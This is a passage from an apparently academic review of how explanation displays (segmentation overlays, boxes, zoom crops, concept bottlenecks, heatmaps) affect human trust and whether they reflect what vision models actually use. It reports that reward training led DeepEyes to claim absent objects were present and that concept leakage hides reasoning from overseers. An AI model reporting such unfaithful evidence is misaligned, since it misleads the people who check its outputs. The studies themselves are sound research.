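Driverless cars also divide a scene into labelled regions. In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) tested showing these regions to passengers. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel to a category, such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle", and the display coloured each category differently.

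In a first study, 32 people watched videos of a simulated drive in which all the coloured regions were correct. Some videos showed the colours over the scene, while others showed them on a tablet in the car. People preferred the overlay to the tablet, and with it they trusted the car more and reported less mental effort.

The second study was more realistic. Its 41 participants watched a video of a drive through the German city of Ulm, once with colours from a real segmentation model and once without. The colours flickered when the model changed its labels, and the researchers kept the flicker as a sign of uncertainty.

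| Average rating | Without colours | With colours |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation | 16.6 | 21.0 |
| Trust | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mental effort | 8.1 | 8.9 |

Only the difference in awareness was significant. People rated their own awareness, and the study didn't test whether they noticed when the model missed a pedestrian or mistook one object for another.

The average trust rating may hide opposite reactions. One participant said, "The visualization made me realize, how bad the recognition still works", and admitted trusting the car too much without it. But on average, people rated the car's ability to recognise objects more highly when they saw the colours, even with the flicker, so many seem to have taken the display as evidence of competence.

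In a later study of similar displays, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) found that people who disliked a display also thought less of the car's abilities. The study, *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, also found signs that people generally trust automated vehicles too much. If the look of a display affects how people judge the system behind it, neat masks could lead them to trust a bad detector more than they should.

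Coloured regions don't seem to stop people from seeing what matters in a scene. *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* reports two experiments on hazard perception, in which scenes with only some types of object coloured usually worked as well as a realistic view, and sometimes better. This is encouraging for labelling tools, which could colour only the objects the rule mentions. But spotting a road hazard is a different task from spotting an object the detector has missed.

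### Liking an explanation and judging better with it

People generally want explanations, even when these do little to improve their judgement. In HIVE, explanations often failed to help participants tell right predictions from wrong ones. Even so, participants said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were more accurate than one with them, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses, such as driving.

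A display can also improve people's judgments without getting better ratings. In Ford and Keane's study, typical examples helped people judge wrong labels, but people didn't rate them as more helpful than the most similar examples, and trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly either. A satisfaction survey alone would not have identified the better display.

Trust is just as unreliable as a measure of success. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a review, covers seven studies of medical imaging and reports that explanations were associated with significantly higher trust in four of them. Higher trust is an improvement only if the systems deserved it. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who agreed with the AI's diagnosis trusted it slightly more when its reasons overlapped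 with their own. The correlation was only 0.087, but this effect could do harm if a system gave familiar reasons for a wrong diagnosis.

Feedback can give people a more realistic view of their own understanding. In HIVE, people's ratings of how well they understood a method fell slightly after they learned their scores, and several said they had done worse than they expected. A labelling tool could give similar feedback by occasionally asking users to check pictures whose correct labels are already known, with some deliberately mislabelled. HEPHA users already set aside labelled pictures to measure the accuracy of the rules. With a few more of these, the tool could also measure how many wrong labels users catch and how many right ones they reject.

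## Are the displayed objects what the label rests on?

In a tool like HEPHA, the label rests on the displayed objects because the rule computes it only from the detections. If a system labels pictures with an ordinary neural network and draws boxes afterwards, the boxes may have nothing to do with the label. Vision-language models that produce both a box and an answer fall between these two cases, and tests show that how closely the answer depends on the box varies widely between models.

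### Removing the table

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explanation is reliable for debugging only if an experiment could prove it wrong. The claim "this label depends on the table" meets that standard because a researcher can remove the table, run the system again and see whether the label changes.

The tester can delete the table's box or erase the table from the picture. Suppose three systems each label a kitchen "conference room" and show a box around its table:

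| System | Delete the box, rerun the later stages | Erase the table, rerun everything |
|---|---|---|
| Rule over detections | The clause "table and no cabinet" becomes false, so the label goes unless another clause is true | The label goes in the same way if the detector stops reporting a table |
| Ordinary classifier, boxes added afterwards | The label can't change, because no later stage reads the box | The label changes only if the network was using the table |
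| Vision-language model with a box and an answer | The answer may or may not change | The answer may or may not change |

With a rule, the user can work out by hand how deleting a box would affect the label. Deleting the lamp's box doesn't change it, because no clause mentions lamps. The display is faithful as long as the tool shows exactly what it passes to the rule, with the same cut-off score, and with masks if the rule uses them.

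Erasing the table from the picture also tests the detector, which might report a table partly because of the chairs around it. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found this kind of error in vision-language models. When the object in a question was removed from the image, the models often still answered "yes" with confidence, apparently because of the surrounding scene. If a detector did the same, the display would still show the rule's input accurately, but it wouldn't explain why the detector reported a table. The user would need to fix the detector rather than the rule.

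An unchanged label doesn't prove that the table was irrelevant. If the detector also reports ten folding chairs in the kitchen, two clauses are true, and the label stays the same if the user removes only the table or only the chairs. The user would have to remove both to change the label.

A changed label can mislead too, because editing a picture may affect the system in unintended ways. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) checks for this with two kinds of edit to the same 500 pictures. A model's answer changed in 9.4% of cases when an image editor removed one object, and in 3.6% when the editor redrew the picture with nothing removed. A user who tries this test should therefore compare both kinds of edit.

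The researchers also used the test on written explanations from eight models. They measured how far removing each object shifted the probabilities of the possible answers, and whether the explanation mentioned that object. The correlation between the size of the shift and being mentioned averaged 0.30 and 0.26 on two collections when the models answered first, and 0.20 and 0.13 when they explained first. An object that the explanation leaves out may therefore still affect the answer.

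### Boxes and descriptions added afterwards

*Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) describes a system that decides whether a picture supports or contradicts a written claim and gives a justification in words. A language model then extracts a phrase from the justification, and Grounding DINO draws boxes around whatever the phrase names. The boxes let a user compare the justification with the picture, but correcting them can't change the decision, because the system makes it before the boxes are drawn.

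Even an accurate description of a picture may have little to do with a classifier's label. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, tested this by moving a network's internal representation of a picture slightly towards a description:

influence = label's score after the move − label's score before it

If the network relies on what a description names, that description's influence should be positive. With one earlier explanation method and the network ResNet-18, the top description had a negative influence for 43.8% of the pictures. For a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, earlier methods produced descriptions such as "birdseed", which was in the picture but is no reason to choose that species.

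The researchers' own method, FaithTrace, chose "orange mottled plumage" for the same bird. Its top descriptions had a negative influence for only 3.7% of the pictures, but a low figure was to be expected because FaithTrace selects descriptions by this measure.

A user might fix the wrong thing. Suppose an ordinary classifier calls a kitchen a conference room because of its carpet, while the screen shows a correct box around the table. The user might add many pictures of kitchens with tables to the training data, which would help only if some of those kitchens had carpets.

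### Do vision-language models use the regions they choose?

Some vision-language models can zoom in on part of an image by choosing a box, receiving an enlarged crop of that region and then continuing their written reasoning. The crop appears to be the evidence for the answer, and researchers can test whether it is by secretly replacing it.

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced the image crops used by two models, DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, with regions that barely overlapped the original boxes. On V\*, a set of questions about small objects in large pictures, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points for DeepEyes and 1.6 for Pixel Reasoner, and neither change was statistically significant. When they instead put mistakes into the written reasoning and left the crops alone, accuracy fell by 13.1 and 8.2 points, so these models' answers depended much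 more on the text than on the crops.

That isn't true of every model. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, gave six models random crops from the same picture whenever they tried to zoom. The table shows accuracy on V\*:

| Model | No zooming | Real crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
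| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |

The crops clearly affected the last three models, but the fall in accuracy exaggerates how much useful evidence they normally got from zooming. These models often detected that a crop didn't match their request and kept zooming, reaching the zoom limit in 50% to 85% of cases. When the researchers made them answer at that point, accuracy was still well below its level with real crops.

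The researchers also subtracted the model's probability for the most likely wrong answer from its probability for the right one, which gives a margin between −1 and 1. In DeepEyes, this margin grew by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one, so most of the increase came from zooming, regardless of what the crop showed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the margin grew by 0.20 after a real crop and hardly at all after a random one.

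Commercial models can depend on their crops too. *VisualNeedle* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on searches in crowded pictures and found that blacking out the crops removed much of the benefit of zooming. With random crops, the models scored 23.67% and 25.67%, better than without zooming but worse than with real crops. Developers can also build in this dependence. The model in *VGR* (2025) re-reads the part of the picture inside its box, and its accuracy fell substantially when researchers substituted a random region.

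A model's description of a crop can be as misleading as the crop itself. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models crops that either contained the object in question or didn't. DeepEyes described the object as present in 98.8% of the crops that lacked it. Another model, CodeV, described the object as absent in 87.9% of the crops that contained it, even though its developers had trained it with rewards for zooming in on the right region.

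Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training questions are to blame. If a model can answer a question without zooming, it gets the reward whether or not it uses the crop. When they repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy on V\* without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its rate of false sightings rose from 51.7% to 100%. They then trained a model on questions that met this condition:

accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy without it ≥ δ

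where δ is a minimum improvement that they set in advance. They kept updating the selection as the model improved, and also rewarded it for answering directly when it didn't need to zoom. The resulting model correctly judged whether the object was present in 94.5% of the crops.

If a labelling tool used a model like DeepEyes, a user could move a box to the right place and get the same wrong label. The user might then conclude that the region didn't matter, when the model hadn't used the correction. A developer could avoid this by testing the model with swapped crops before letting users edit its boxes.

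Even when a model uses the box, the rest of the picture may matter. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) found that four models answered questions about medical images less accurately when they were shown only a crop, even if the crop contained exactly the right region. A tool that lets users redraw regions should probably highlight the new region instead of hiding everything else.

### Neat boxes around the wrong object

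A box can also be convincing because it closely fits an object, even if it is the wrong one. In *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six models to box the object that matched a description. Between 27.8% and 48.3% of each model's errors were boxes that hardly overlapped the right object (an IoU below 0.1). Of these boxes, 72.6% surrounded another object that people had marked in the picture. Someone who checks only whether a box fits an object would miss many of these errors.

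The models' confidence in their coordinates is a poor guide to which boxes are wrong. Given one right box and one wrong box, confidence was higher for the right one only 61% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated a second box from the model's internal state just before it wrote the coordinates, and treated disagreement between the two boxes as a sign of error. If people reviewed the most suspicious fifth of the boxes, they would catch 60.7% of wrong-object errors with this signal added to an existing error detector, compared with 50.5% using the detector alone. The share of all errors caught barely changed, so the method is most useful when confusing two objects is worse than drawing a loose box.

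Some systems have a detector propose boxes and a vision-language model choose among them. *HKVLM* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why such a system fails: the detector never proposed the right region, or the system chose the wrong one. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, measured both, using

accuracy = share of objects proposed × share of those chosen correctly

On three standard collections of everyday photographs, the detector's 300 proposals included the right object at least 99.8% of the time. A simple selector chose the wrong one for 21% of the descriptions in two collections and 29% in the third. Almost all the errors therefore came from choosing among the proposals, so lowering the detector's cut-off wouldn't help. The right box was usually among the selector's top five, so a tool could show those five and let the user pick.

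The selectors did much worse on pictures from another collection, which mostly showed kinds of object they hadn't been trained to select. Their accuracy was between 19% and 28%, while the Qwen models were right about 80% of the time when they wrote the coordinates themselves. A selector that works well on pictures of kitchens may therefore be a bad choice for specialist pictures.

A model can also find the right object and still give the wrong answer, so a correct box is weak evidence for the label beside it. In *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026), models chose one of four marked boxes and answered a question. When they chose the right box, only 34.8% to 53.3% of their answers were correct, depending on the model.

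### Concepts that carry hidden information

A concept bottleneck model computes its label from named concepts, but it does not offer the same guarantee as a rule. The concept values are usually scores between 0 and 1, and small differences between scores can carry information unrelated to the named concept. Researchers call this leakage.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They trained one network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and another to decide from those scores alone whether the digit was odd or even. None of the pictures showed a 4 or a 5, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". The second network should therefore have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

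This is possible because the score for "is a 4" depends on how much a picture looks like a 4. A 9 and a 0 can get different scores even though neither is a 4, and the second network can learn to use the difference.

In another experiment, the label was "yes" if at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. If one of these is positive and the other negative, the label depends on the third. The researchers measured performance by the probability that a random "yes" example gets a higher score than a random "no" example, counting ties as half. Half the examples of each kind are undecidable from the two concepts, so a random pair is tied a quarter of the time. The best possible result from the true concept values is therefore

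1 − ½ × ¼ = 0.875

The trained model reached 0.999, so its two scores must also have carried information about the third number.

Leakage makes corrections less predictable. A user who sets "striped chest" to 1 may also erase hidden information about the bird's wings, and the label may change for a reason the screen doesn't show. If the screen shows only whether each concept is on or off, two pictures can have the same displayed values and still get different labels.

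Using true-or-false values inside the model reduces leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), it brought accuracy back down to about 50% on artificial data whose concepts were designed to be useless. RAPID and HEPHA also use true-or-false predicates, which should prevent most leakage of this kind. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless true-or-false concepts could together carry more information than expected.

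Rules can also rely on a detector's consistent mistakes. If a detector names every kitchen island an "altar", FOIL may use "altar" to recognise kitchens. The clause would look like nonsense but work well, and a user who deleted it would make the labels worse. The user would see the detector's mistake by looking at the boxes named "altar" before editing.

Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always bad. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that it hides a model's reasoning from the people overseeing it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. For example, a model with no concept for "scales" may need hidden information to recognise reptiles. The paper proposes judging such models partly by whether their labels become more accurate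 when people supply the correct concept values.

That is a sensible test of whether corrections help on average, but a user can't learn from it why one picture got its label. In a labelling tool, adding "scales" to the vocabulary would be a better fix where possible, because users could then see the missing evidence.

### Looking for an unknown cue

Heatmaps also may not reveal a misleading cue unless the user already suspects it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in training pictures. The cues were a striped pattern, a blurred background and a hospital tag, which they put on hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty.

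To confirm that a model relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures the model had given other labels. They counted the model as faulty if it then switched more than 85% of these pictures to the label associated with the cue. This test is the reverse of the removal test and doesn't require a heatmap.

Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when a faulty model was given a picture containing it. But they also tended to highlight the tag when a sound model did not use it, and heatmaps of pictures without the tag did not clearly show that the model was faulty. The blur was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it.

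They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess classifiers of dog breeds. Some participants were told about possible misleading cues and others weren't. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
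|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how strongly a prediction responds to a concept someone chose to test. It was the only method that led people to reject the faulty model, and only when they knew about the possible cues. When they didn't know about the cues, all three explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, which was not enough for people to reject it.

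*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Its method compares explanations of faulty models with explanations of sound ones. This comparison is hard for the user of a labelling tool, who normally has only one model and doesn't know whether it is sound.

A readable rule makes it easier for users to find some cues they didn't suspect. If a tool recognises gila woodpeckers by the cactus, the word "cactus" has to appear in the rule, where a user can notice it. Reliance on a blurred background is harder to discover, because the blur may change which objects the detector finds without appearing as a box or a word in the rule.
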